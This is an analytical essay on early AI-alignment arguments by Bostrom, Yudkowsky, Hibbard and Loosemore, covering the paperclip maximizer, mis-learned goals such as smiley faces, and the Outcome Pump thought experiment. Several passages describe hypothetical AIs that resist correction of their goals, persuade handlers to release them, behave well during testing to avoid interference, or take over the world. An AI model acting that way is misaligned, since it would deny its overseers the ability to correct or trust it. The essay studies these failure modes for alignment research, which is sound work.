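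In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that the AI might have this power. He expected getting from human-level AI to superintelligence to be much easier than getting from the AI of 2003 to human level, so the final stage might take days instead of years. The first superintelligence could then plan better than anyone else and invent technologies nobody else had. It might be able to kill its opponents, change their minds or block whatever they tried.

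Bostrom thought that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to let it out. He cited Yudkowsky's AI Box Experiment of 2002 as preliminary evidence. Yudkowsky played the AI himself, so the experiment is evidence about what one human can persuade another to do, and only indirectly about what a machine could do.

If the first superintelligence can bring about almost any outcome, its goal largely determines the future. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom warned against assuming that this goal would resemble a human one. A superintelligence could have the supergoal of serving humanity and no wish to rebel or free itself, or it could equally have a goal as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible.

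Bostrom also argued that an AI's top goal would tend to stay the same, because the AI would judge any change by its current goal, like the car-painting AI that resists a switch from green to red. He compared this to a friend who cares about you and therefore wants to go on caring about you. He restricted the argument to agents with a definite top goal, since humans have competing drives and may have no top goal.

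Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence a definite top goal because people could then rely on a friendly AI to stay friendly. But a definite top goal also makes a mistake permanent, since an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would resist any attempt to change that goal. His recommendation is therefore good only if the builders get the goal right before the AI becomes too powerful to correct.

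He thought the builders could make that easier by asking the superintelligence to work out what they would have wanted after thinking about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. They would not have to write out everything they wanted. This guards against clumsy wording, but it still needs an AI that is trying to help, so he thought the builders had to be careful about the top goal.

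### A superintelligence that serves only a few

In both papers, Bostrom warns about a superintelligence that works as its builders intended. In the 2002 paper, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a stable world government. The future then reflects the "idiosyncratic values" of the superintelligence's owners or designers, and Bostrom classed this as a shriek if those values were bad enough. In the 2003 paper, the same danger arises when builders give the AI the goal of serving only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

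Bostrom thought that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. He did not think the exact shares mattered much, because if a superintelligence could produce enormous wealth, even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life. Whoever controls the AI would therefore give up little by being generous, although this doesn't give them a motive to do so.

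Bostrom also described a "false utopia", a world that we might now judge desirable but in which people have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. Even so, he concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected someone to build it eventually, and a friendly superintelligence could protect humanity from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to face the risks of both.

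### The paperclip example

The 2003 paper mentions paperclips twice, first to show that an AI can have an arbitrary goal and then to show the consequences of such a goal. In the second passage, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the AI's goal system, and making paperclips becomes its top goal. The AI then converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into facilities for making them.

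People soon objected that such an AI would think about what paperclips are for. In a 2004 exchange on SL4, a correspondent suggested that it might switch to plastic, then to report covers because they hold paper together better, and finally to magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of this would matter to a mind whose only goal was paperclips. Holding paper together is a human purpose, which the AI could understand fully while still making paperclips.

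It is not certain who thought of the paperclip example. The earliest known public mention is Yudkowsky's passing reference, in a message to the Extropian list on 11 March 2003, to an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom's paper was for a conference that began in late July, but he must have written it some time before, and it credits nobody. Yudkowsky remembers writing a fuller message and in 2023 offered $200 to anyone who could find it. In MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he said "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could be Bostrom.

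The attribution in *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, has also changed. Its edit history shows that the credit moved from Bostrom's paper to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. The surviving record suggests that Yudkowsky was the first to use the example in public, but it can't show which of them had the idea first.

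Yudkowsky has also complained that people misunderstand the paperclip example. In the conversation with Harris, a podcast host, he said he had been answering someone who felt humans had no right to constrain minds smarter than themselves, since whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He replied that the AI might end up with a "randomly rolled" goal, best satisfied by some tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. If each object counts once, the AI can make more of them from the same matter by making them tiny. He chose paperclips as an example of something worthless even to people with a very broad view of what might be valuable.

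In the popular version, the owner of a paperclip factory tells an AI to make paperclips and it goes too far. Yudkowsky objected that the first general AI would come from a research laboratory, whose staff would not be foolish enough to give it such an order. He worried that they would try to give it a sensible goal and fail, because making an AI acquire and keep a particular goal is technically difficult. *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, now uses a different name for the example to avoid this confusion. It calls the popular version an *outer alignment failure*, in which humans give the AI the wrong goal, and Yudkowsky's version an *inner alignment failure*, in which they give it one goal and its internal processes arrive at another.

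The March 2003 message is too brief to confirm that Yudkowsky already meant this, but a joke he posted that October is consistent with his later account. In *HUMOR: Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (Yudkowsky, 2003), players of a role-playing game who badly fail at building a Friendly AI roll three ten-sided dice to find out what happens.

Bostrom wrote that a mistake in designing the goal system could result in an AI that wants paperclips. His version also differs from the factory story, because he did not say that anyone had asked for paperclips. His wording allows for both an outer and an inner failure.

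### Sorting by outcome and sorting by error

Bostrom didn't need to settle which kind of failure he meant, because his classes depend on what happens to humanity. Yudkowsky's depend on what the builders got wrong, both in the labels of 2001 and in his later division into technical and philosophical failures. Three scenarios come out differently in the two schemes:

| Scenario | Bostrom: outcome for humanity | Yudkowsky: builders' error |
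| --- | --- | --- |
| The builders try to make an AI helpful, but it acquires a goal of its own and turns the Earth into paperclips | Bang | Technical failure |
| The builders make an AI that serves only them, and it works | Shriek, depending on their values | None |
| An AI builds the world its makers asked for, which turns out to be a false utopia | Shriek, or whimper if the loss is gradual | Philosophical failure |

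Bostrom's scheme classes the paperclip AI as a bang whether or not its builders asked for paperclips. Builders who asked for them would have to prevent the disaster by choosing a better goal, while builders who didn't would have to learn how their AI acquires its goals. Yudkowsky's scheme separates the two cases, but his "technical failure" also covers an AI that stops working on its first day and harms nobody.

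Yudkowsky's categories cover errors by builders who mean well, so they have a serious gap: they leave out an AI that serves only its makers. Such an AI isn't a technical failure, because the builders understood their code and got what they wanted. Better engineering would only make this outcome more secure. It isn't clearly a philosophical failure either, because success would help someone.

Yudkowsky's scheme attributes the false utopia to the builders' idea of a good world but doesn't indicate how much has been lost. Bostrom's scheme classifies it by how much has been lost, which can't be judged without an account of what is desirable.

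### From an odd goal to a catastrophe

Calling the paperclip AI a bang assumes that it would pursue its goal at humanity's expense, which is plausible for this particular AI. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the value of an outcome to the AI as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts. The AI can therefore always use more matter, including the matter in human bodies. But the example is meant to stand for odd goals in general, and with most of them, more matter may not always help.

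In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the general claim by using decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would lean towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more choices open. He did not find a general tendency towards self-preservation or acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies he did find only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

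An agent might keep its choices open because its favourite outcome is then more likely to remain available. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, while another lets the agent choose later among three different outcomes. If the agent's preferences over the four outcomes are random, its favourite is among the three with probability 3/4. Most such agents would therefore keep their choices open, but a quarter would take the action that leads to a single outcome.

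The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave a partial reply in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He agreed that the tendency may often predict little, because we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. But he argued that it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In the calculation above, if the second action opened up a thousand outcomes instead of three, the agent would prefer it with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

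Bostrom had this kind of agent in mind, because he thought the first superintelligence might have no rivals. Someone who expects gradual growth and many competing systems, as Hanson did, can accept that AIs may have very odd goals and still doubt that one of them would destroy humanity.

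## Technical failure and philosophical failure

Yudkowsky's division between technical and philosophical failure takes up a few pages of the chapter he wrote for Bostrom and Cirkovic. His definitions address the builder as "you":

- *Technical failure*: the AI "does not work the way you think it should", because "you have failed to understand the true workings of your own code".
- *Philosophical failure*: you aim at "the wrong thing", and "even if you succeeded you would still fail to help anyone or benefit humanity".

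He adds later that in a technical failure the code runs exactly as written, but the programmers were wrong about what it would do.

A project can fail both philosophically and technically, by trying to build the wrong thing and also failing to build it. Yudkowsky called the border between the two kinds of failure thin because technical knowledge makes most philosophical failures "much easier to explain". In theory, builders should decide what they want and then work out how to get it, but he thought that in practice they often need a deep technical understanding to work out what they want.

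### Programming in a political system

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is communism. In the late nineteenth century many honest and intelligent people advocated it, without the example of Soviet Russia to warn them. They expected labourers to work less and live better. He chose well-meaning people on purpose, because anyone who blames every catastrophe on evil or stupidity will look at themselves, see neither, and conclude that it could never happen to them.

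Now suppose someone programs an AI to implement communism, or libertarianism, or whatever political system they like best. We could call this arrogance, but Yudkowsky thought decision theory gave a useful second description. The choice of communism combines an empirical belief (under communism people will be happier, work fewer hours and own more) with a value judgement (this would be better than what they have now). In standard notation, the expected value of an action *a* is

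EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is how good that outcome is.

For example, suppose successful communism is worth 100, failed communism 0 and the present system 60. An AI that is 90% confident of success values communism at 90 and introduces it. If new evidence lowers its confidence to 20%, the value falls to 20 and the AI keeps the present system. But if the programmers make communism itself the goal, the AI has no reason to do this calculation. Even if it learns everything about life under communism, it will use that knowledge only to introduce communism more effectively.

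Yudkowsky described this as programming "means instead of ends". Ordinary factual errors do less damage. If programmers had somehow built a general AI before Copernicus, it need not have kept their belief that the Sun orbits the Earth. It could have corrected them, provided they understood inference better than astronomy.

He made the same point with chess. A programmer who writes in specific moves gets a machine that plays no better than the programmer. To get a stronger player, the programmer has to write a search for winning moves and give up knowing in advance which moves it will find.

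Bostrom had described the same mistake in 2002, the promotion of a subgoal to a supergoal, but his example involved a mathematical problem instead of a political system. It is a slightly odd illustration of *philosophical* failure, though, because the communists' main error was factual. They reasonably judged that people should be happier and less overworked, and an AI with that goal could have found a better way to reach it. The example doesn't help builders whose ends are mistaken, such as people who care only that everyone is content. Evidence about the world will not correct them or an AI that shares their goal.

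Some people also value a political system partly for its own sake. A libertarian builder, for example, may want people to be free even if freedom makes them poorer.

### Hibbard's plan

The example of technical failure is a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots are inevitably ambiguous, and worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

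In the first stage, fairly simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. In the second, engineers would hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever a machine had just done and unhappiness discouraged it. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values.

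Yudkowsky's quotation from the article stops there. In the next lines, Hibbard added health and wealth to the things a machine should value. He also warned against reducing its values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. So he had thought about what an AI might do with a badly chosen goal, but Yudkowsky questioned whether the machine would learn the concept its teachers had in mind.

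### The tank classifier

Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army to show how a machine can learn the wrong concept. Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set until it labelled all of those correctly. It also labelled the other 100 photographs correctly. But in its own tests, the Pentagon found that the network did no better than chance. In the researchers' photographs the tanks always appeared on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

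This story is almost certainly untrue. Yudkowsky noted that it might be apocryphal and that he could not find a first-hand report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions going back to 1992, concludes that it is "definitely not real as usually told". The versions contradict each other. In some, the network learned to recognise the angle of the shadows or a difference in film development. In others, it had to tell American tanks from Russian ones.

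The story probably grew out of a question at a conference in the 1960s. *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces an email from the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who remembered hearing a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could learn to detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. His account reverses the weather in Yudkowsky's version and includes no failed test at the Pentagon. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post that is also skeptical of the story, gives a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall as a possible source. According to the urban legend essay, the original researchers had assembled their data in a way that avoided the problem.

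The same essay quotes a better-attested story that Marvin Minsky told in 2011. A friend of his in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to tell chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the pages and noticed that one group had single whole notes in one corner, where the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the machine was using this difference to tell them apart. Although the story rests on one man's memory of something that happened long before, it is a firsthand account.

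Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the tank story being true, because the failure is possible even if it never happened to the Army. The story isn't evidence of how common such failures are.

### Why tests miss the error

Yudkowsky followed the tank example with one about smiles. A network trained on smiling and frowning faces might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. He asked whether a superintelligence that took its values from such a network would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

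The builders could miss this error in the following way:

1. The AI learns a rule for what counts as a smile. The builders intend "a happy person smiling", but the AI learns "anything with this shape".
2. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing tasks that please people. Both rules therefore recommend the same behaviour.
3. The builders test the AI on new tasks. These share an assumption with the old ones, that smiles come from people, so the AI passes.
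4. The AI becomes far more intelligent than its builders and gets technology of its own. It can now make smile-shaped objects directly, in enormous numbers, and for the first time the two rules recommend different things.
5. The builders try to correct it. The AI resists, because the correction would lead to fewer of the things it counts as smiles.

Yudkowsky called the difference between steps 2 and 4 a *context change*. More tests of the kind in step 3 don't help. If an AI is certain to pass whether it has the right rule or the wrong one, then someone who starts with even odds between the two should still have even odds after a thousand passes.

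In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky gave a mathematical reason why examples alone can't settle which rule an AI has learned. In a small version of the argument, each image has 2 × 2 pixels, each black or white, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible images. A concept sorts those 16 images into positive and negative, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the images, 2⁶ = 64 concepts agree with every label. For each unlabeled image, 32 of these concepts count it as positive and 32 as negative.

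Yudkowsky used images of 256 × 256 pixels. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images and 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) possible concepts. Nobody could label more than a negligible fraction of the images. How a learner classifies the rest depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others.

The count shows that success in training does not guarantee success elsewhere, but it doesn't show that failure is likely, because learners do not pick at random among the concepts that fit. A learner whose biases resemble ours might apply "smile" to new cases much as we would. The builders would then be relying on those biases and should know what they are.

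In the comments on *Magical Categories*, one reader pointed out that the AI might have a further reason to behave well during testing. If it values every smile equally, the few smiles it gets from its programmers are worth almost nothing next to the number it could make later. Once it realises this, it pleases the programmers mainly to keep them from interfering. It might even tell them that it had grasped the morality behind their training.

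This difference affects whether tests would work. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI deceives nobody and hasn't had the opportunity to behave differently, so testers could expose the problem by giving it what looks like a chance to make fake smiles. In the commenter's version, an AI that recognises the test will turn the chance down.

### "Surely the AI will know that is not what we meant"

Yudkowsky expected this objection and replied that "the code is the AI", not something the AI can look over and return if the code does the wrong thing. The AI may know that its builders wanted happy people, but that knowledge changes its behaviour only if something in the code makes it act on what they wanted.

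Programmers joke about an instruction called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which would make a computer carry out the programmer's intention instead of the literal command. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to write something like this, code that cares whether it is the wrong code. But someone would have to write it, and Hibbard didn't mention it in his proposal. They could also get it wrong. If they defined "what I mean" as whatever leaves the programmer most satisfied with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite the programmers' brains so that they were satisfied. Yudkowsky claimed only that DWIM was a major technical challenge, not that this outcome was inevitable.

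This is a good answer to people who think intelligence is enough, but it leaves open how hard the challenge is. An AI that already understands what people mean has part of what it needs, but its builders still have to make that understanding govern its choices.

### The dispute with Hibbard

Hibbard's objection to the draft chapter led to an exchange of long emails on public mailing lists in June 2006. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason".

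Hibbard first complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Reinforcement learning is a general framework in which an agent learns to act so as to get more reward, and many algorithms fit it. Hibbard had never proposed using the sort of network in the tank story. Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard hadn't described any algorithm that avoided the problem, and that it was too easy to say some unspecified algorithm would. By that reasoning, he wrote, he could claim that all you need for Friendly AI is a computer program.

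Hibbard was right about the terms, but his 2001 plan had a stage in which machines learned to recognise happiness from examples, and the problem can arise there whatever algorithm they use. It can also arise with reinforcement. The LessWrong post with Fredkin's email is mainly about a man who taught his dog to roll over in two sessions while sitting on the floor. In the third session he sat in a chair, and the dog shuffled a few feet to the right, crashed into the wall and fell over. It had learned to point its head at its owner and shuffle right until it flipped.

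Hibbard's second complaint was that the scenario contradicts itself, because its AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He expected that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone else wants. The AI can easily see that a smiley face isn't a human face, just as any program can see that two photographs contain different pixels. The pictures carry no label that says which ones its builders would like it to make. He set out an example with two sets of data, which he used again in *Magical Categories* with slightly different items:

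| | Counts as a smile | Doesn't count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels in training | Three human smiles | Frowns, cats, a boat, a car |
| What the builders want later | A fourth human smile | Molecular smiley faces, galaxies, more cats and frowns |
| What the AI may do later | A fourth human smile, molecular smiley faces | Galaxies, more cats and frowns |

Both of the later rows fit the training labels. Yudkowsky added that if the army had wanted to detect the weather, a network that detected tanks would have looked just as stupid. He admitted that he had spent years judging how stupid something was by how far it was from his own goals.

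He was right about this, and the scenario contains no contradiction. Hibbard even agreed that his wording, "classify in the same way humans do", was better than "recognize as accurately as any human".

But Hibbard made a better argument when he answered Yudkowsky on 15 June. He wrote that humans broadly agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do if agreeing with humans is what reinforces its learning. Everyone agrees, for example, that a molecular smiley face isn't a human. Hibbard was now making agreement with people part of the design, rather than assuming that intelligence automatically produces the right categories.

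He had proposed such a design in 2004, with two layers. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and human agreement reinforces it. The second learns how to act, and the happiness that the first layer recognises reinforces it. The AI would keep learning what happiness is instead of having a fixed definition.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the AI now has to recognise agreement and could get that wrong too. He imagined molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!", and later imagined an AI mass-producing things that it judges to be similar to programmers saying yes.

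This criticism is partly fair. Continued learning fixes one weakness of the 2001 plan, because people could keep correcting the AI when new kinds of cases turned up. But it does not stop a powerful AI from producing the agreement itself. Hibbard's description also contains a circularity, because the agreement comes from "the currently recognized set of humans". If the first layer is wrong about who is human, that changes whose agreement counts.

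Hibbard also asked for a harder test case, in which the AI would treat death as the worst possible unhappiness, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness by something like an average, so that it gained nothing by increasing their number. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and learn what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky dismissed most of the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

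The two men were partly arguing about different kinds of failure. Most of Hibbard's list is about choosing a better goal, which would prevent philosophical failures. Yudkowsky was asking how any goal gets into the machine. Hibbard's list deserved a better answer than it got, because installing the wrong goal perfectly is also a disaster.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether the criticism was fair. By then Hibbard had repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably fail, and he asked Yudkowsky to quote the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage because it was clearer to outsiders, and promised a footnote. The published footnote mentions Hibbard's reply and the two-layer system, but not that he had withdrawn the plan quoted in the main text.

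Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim in the emails than in the chapter. In the chapter he asked whether the galaxy would end up full of smiley faces. In the emails he said he was arguing that Hibbard's proposal *does* destroy the world. His argument justifies asking the question, but to establish the stronger claim he would have needed to know which concept the AI would learn.

### Magical categories

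Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2008 to explain why intelligent people find plans like Hibbard's convincing. He thought they use words such as "happy" or "good" as *magical categories*, simple words that are supposed to supply everything the AI needs.

These words are harder to teach than they look because our values help determine what they cover. Someone classifying paintings may say that a painted face like the Mona Lisa's is obviously smiling, but to someone deciding what a superintelligence should make, a tiny sculpture of a smiling face is obviously not a smile.

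New technology also creates cases that nobody had to consider before. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a long moral and legal dispute. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support would be murder. No one then was on life support, so the considerations that matter to us did not affect how anyone labelled the pictures.

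This argument is stronger than the one about smiley faces. Hibbard could answer that one by pointing to human consensus, but people did not agree about Schiavo's case. Hibbard had allowed for ambiguous cases and promised only that the AI would follow consensus where one exists. That may be enough for a machine that labels pictures, but a superintelligence that can change the world would keep running into cases where people have no settled view yet.

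Yudkowsky then granted, for the sake of argument, that the AI learns a concept covering exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. The AI still behaves well while it is weak, but once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies.

### Loosemore's objection

In a 2014 essay on the site of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a broader version of Hibbard's charge. He called the smiley-face case the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and paired it with the "Maverick Nanny", an AI that tries to make people happy by putting them on a dopamine drip. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* argues that such AIs are so incoherent that we can dismiss them as extremely implausible. Loosemore expected a real AI with this flaw to notice the incoherence and modify itself, which would probably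 make it safer.

Loosemore also asked how the AI could have become dangerous. He argued that an AI that makes such absurd mistakes about happiness should have been making similar ones throughout its development, so he would expect it to be too stupid ever to reach superintelligence.

Loosemore attributed to his opponents a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that an AI would never doubt the conclusions of its own reasoning. A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion, replied that the scenarios need only a narrower assumption, that the AI doesn't treat its *goal* as a belief that might be false. It can still doubt any of its beliefs. If its goal is to bring human brains as close as possible to a certain chemical state, learning that people hate this doesn't show it that it has made an error. In the same discussion, Loosemore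 reported that Omohundro had accepted in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs he and others were describing, while another participant denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believed it.

The narrower reply addresses the charge of incoherence. In the smiley-face case, the AI's goal conflicts with its builders' intentions, but nothing inside the AI is inconsistent. The AI has no reason to repair itself unless its goal already refers to what its builders meant.

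Loosemore's question about development is harder to dismiss. If an AI learns all its concepts in the same way, and that way produces absurd ones, it should fail at engineering too. But a wrong belief about steel makes bridges fall down, so the AI has to revise it to get anything done, while a wrong goal causes no such setbacks. The AI can predict exactly which things people call smiles and still go on making something else.

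That is possible only if the AI's goal is separate from its improving knowledge of the world, and one could reasonably ask why anyone would build it that way. Hibbard's 2001 plan separated the two by fixing an early machine's idea of happiness in its more intelligent successors. Loosemore's objection is therefore a good reason not to adopt that design, but it doesn't show that the design would be safe.

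### Hard cases, and outer and inner alignment

If a machine learns the intended category of smiles perfectly, its failure is hard to place in Yudkowsky's scheme. In one sense, its makers understood their code. They wanted happy people but built a machine that pursues smiles, which looks like the philosophical failure of building the wrong thing. Yet they also failed to foresee how a powerful AI would get smiles, which looks like a technical failure.

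Whether this failure is technical or philosophical depends on the project's goal. If the goal was to build a machine that produces human smiles, the project succeeded but helped nobody, so the failure is philosophical. If the goal was to make people happy by way of smiles, the machine does not work as its makers thought it would, so the failure is technical. Yudkowsky had allowed for the two categories to overlap, as they do here. The distinction matters because better training data might fix the AI that makes molecular smiley faces but would not fix the one that produces human smiles.

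Hibbard's actual plan used voices, body language, health and wealth as well as faces. Faking all of these would be harder than faking a smile, but an AI could still pursue the signs of a good life without bringing one about.

Later writers split failures between outer alignment (people give the AI the wrong goal) and inner alignment (the AI ends up with a goal other than the one they gave it). This sounds like Yudkowsky's division under new names, but the cases don't line up:

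| Case | Yudkowsky's division | Later division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI faithfully introduces a political system that makes people miserable | Philosophical | Outer |
| A hard-wired recogniser counts molecular smiley faces as smiles, and the AI makes them | Technical | Outer or inner |
| The recogniser is perfect, and the AI forces people to smile | Both | Outer |
| The builders reward exactly the right thing, but the AI comes to want something else | Technical | Inner |
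| The program crashes on its first day | Technical | Neither |

Yudkowsky's division depends on whether the builders were wrong about their code or about what would be good for people. The later division depends on where the wrong goal came from. Builders who know exactly what would be good for people can still write down a goal that doesn't match it, because they misjudge what their code will reward. This is a technical failure in Yudkowsky's division and an outer failure in the later one.

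The second row has two answers because Hibbard's design has two learning stages. One machine learns to recognise happiness, and a second learns to act on what the first recognises. If the finished recogniser counts as the goal people gave the second machine, they gave it the wrong goal and the failure is an outer one. If the goal is instead what people tried to convey with their labelled examples, the first machine learned a different goal, and the failure looks more like an inner one.

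## The hidden complexity of wishes

Builders who know what they want can still write down the wrong goal. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a November 2007 blog post by Yudkowsky, gives an example in which the wish is decent and the machine granting it has no mind, so neither malice nor stupidity can explain what goes wrong.

### The Outcome Pump

The *Outcome Pump* is a pocket device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin comes up heads, because the Pump resets every future in which it lands on tails. The Pump can't break the laws of physics. If the owner asks for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before that outcome can occur.

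The owner can also set a separate chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has a 1% chance, the odds of tails to heads go from 1:1 to 99:1.

In the story, the Pump's owner is in a wheelchair and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump can't process English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. He holds up a photograph of his mother's head and shoulders, has the Pump pick out the rest of her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

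The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button. The Pump almost certainly resets any future in which the owner presses the button, which should rule out results he would regret. But as he reaches for it, a burning beam falls on him and kills him. The safeguard has the same fault as the wish, because it detects only a button press when what matters is whether he regrets the result.

The wisher could have forbidden outcomes in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume, but then his mother could fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. Each such patch records his judgement of one bad outcome he imagined, and he would also need a patch for every bad outcome he had failed to imagine. A human rescuer needs no patches, because they would never think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky compared this to the biologists who expected restraint in breeding and didn't think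 of cannibalism.

### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from the post. Suppose the owner sets the reset chance at 0 if his mother is outside and 0.9999 if she is not. To find the new chance of each outcome, multiply its old chance by its chance of escaping a reset, then divide by the total of these products so that the results add up to 1:

| Outcome | Chance without the Pump | Chance of no reset | Product | Chance with the Pump |
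| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone rescues her | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 9% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| She stays inside | 0.989 | 0.0001 | 0.0000989 | 1% |

The Pump did what he asked, raising her chance of getting out from 1.1% to about 99%. But an explosion remained ten times as likely as a rescue, because both satisfied the wish. A stronger Pump wouldn't help. Even if it reset every future in which she stays inside, the chance of a rescue would be only 1 in 11.

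To change that ratio, he has to specify something that distinguishes a rescue from an explosion, such as her being alive. But she is horribly burned in some of the outcomes where she is alive, so the same problem arises again.

### Wishes that were likely to come true anyway

One commenter thought the post was wrong, arguing that rescuers bring people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out, so an ordinary wish should produce an ordinary rescue. On this view, only wishes for outcomes with a very low prior probability are unsafe.

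The numbers above fit the objection, since the mother had only a 1.1% chance of getting out by any route. If the initial chances were instead 30% for a rescue, 0.1% for an explosion and 69.9% for staying inside, the same wish would give a 99.6% chance of a rescue and a 0.3% chance of an explosion.

If a wish only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, never resets the acceptable ones, and had a probability *p* of coming true without the Pump, then the Pump can multiply the chance of any event by at most 1/*p*. The limit is about 3.3 times for *p* = 0.301 and about 91 times for *p* = 0.011, which is how an explosion could go from 1% to 90% in the second case. The commenter allowed for one exception, that a likely wish can still be dangerous if the disaster was likely too.

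The wish in the story is different, though, because the Pump is more likely to keep a future the further it takes her from the building. With the same favourable chances as before, suppose the Pump keeps a future with a rescue one time in 10,000, one with an explosion that throws her much further away one time in 100, and one in which she stays inside one time in a million. The chance of a rescue falls to about 74% and the chance of an explosion rises to about 25%, because the owner has now asked for as much distance as possible and an explosion moves her further than a firefighter would.

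The commenter suggested a more modest wish. Getting the mother 100 metres away in five seconds might well require an explosion, but allowing twenty minutes leaves time for the fire brigade. He had in mind *quantilizers*, proposed AI designs that pick at random from the better options in a range of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one.

Others asked where the prior probabilities come from. The Pump works on physical probability, regardless of what its owner expects. Over a few minutes, the most probable event might be a small disturbance that sets off a chain reaction in the gas, or one in a firefighter's brain that makes him come early. The participants couldn't agree which was more likely.

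The objection does show that modest wishes to such a device can be safe, contrary to the claim that *no* wish is. But people want a powerful machine mostly for outcomes that are unlikely without it, and the smaller an outcome's probability *p*, the less protection the limit of 1/*p* offers.

### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky divided genies into three kinds:

- genies that one can trust to work out the right wish and grant it
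- genies that make every wish dangerous
- genies without much power or intelligence.

Yudkowsky put the Outcome Pump among the genies for which no wish is safe. The post begins with a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, a group effort to word wishes without loopholes. Its terms include a body that no illness or injury will impair for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. The project assumed a malicious genie that would use any loophole. The Pump doesn't search for loopholes, but its owner still has to close them, because nothing stops it from producing an outcome he forgot to exclude.

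Yudkowsky then listed some things the owner would care about. He would rather his mother were rescued by a fireman than by a giant purple monster, which would traumatise her, but he would prefer the monster to her burning to death. He would accept the death of the family dog if he had to. It is less clear whether he would accept the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy and memory of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor. Any of these might matter, depending on how the Pump gets her out, and he can't tell in advance which will.

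Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A safe genie has to judge outcomes as the wisher does, so it doesn't need a wish.

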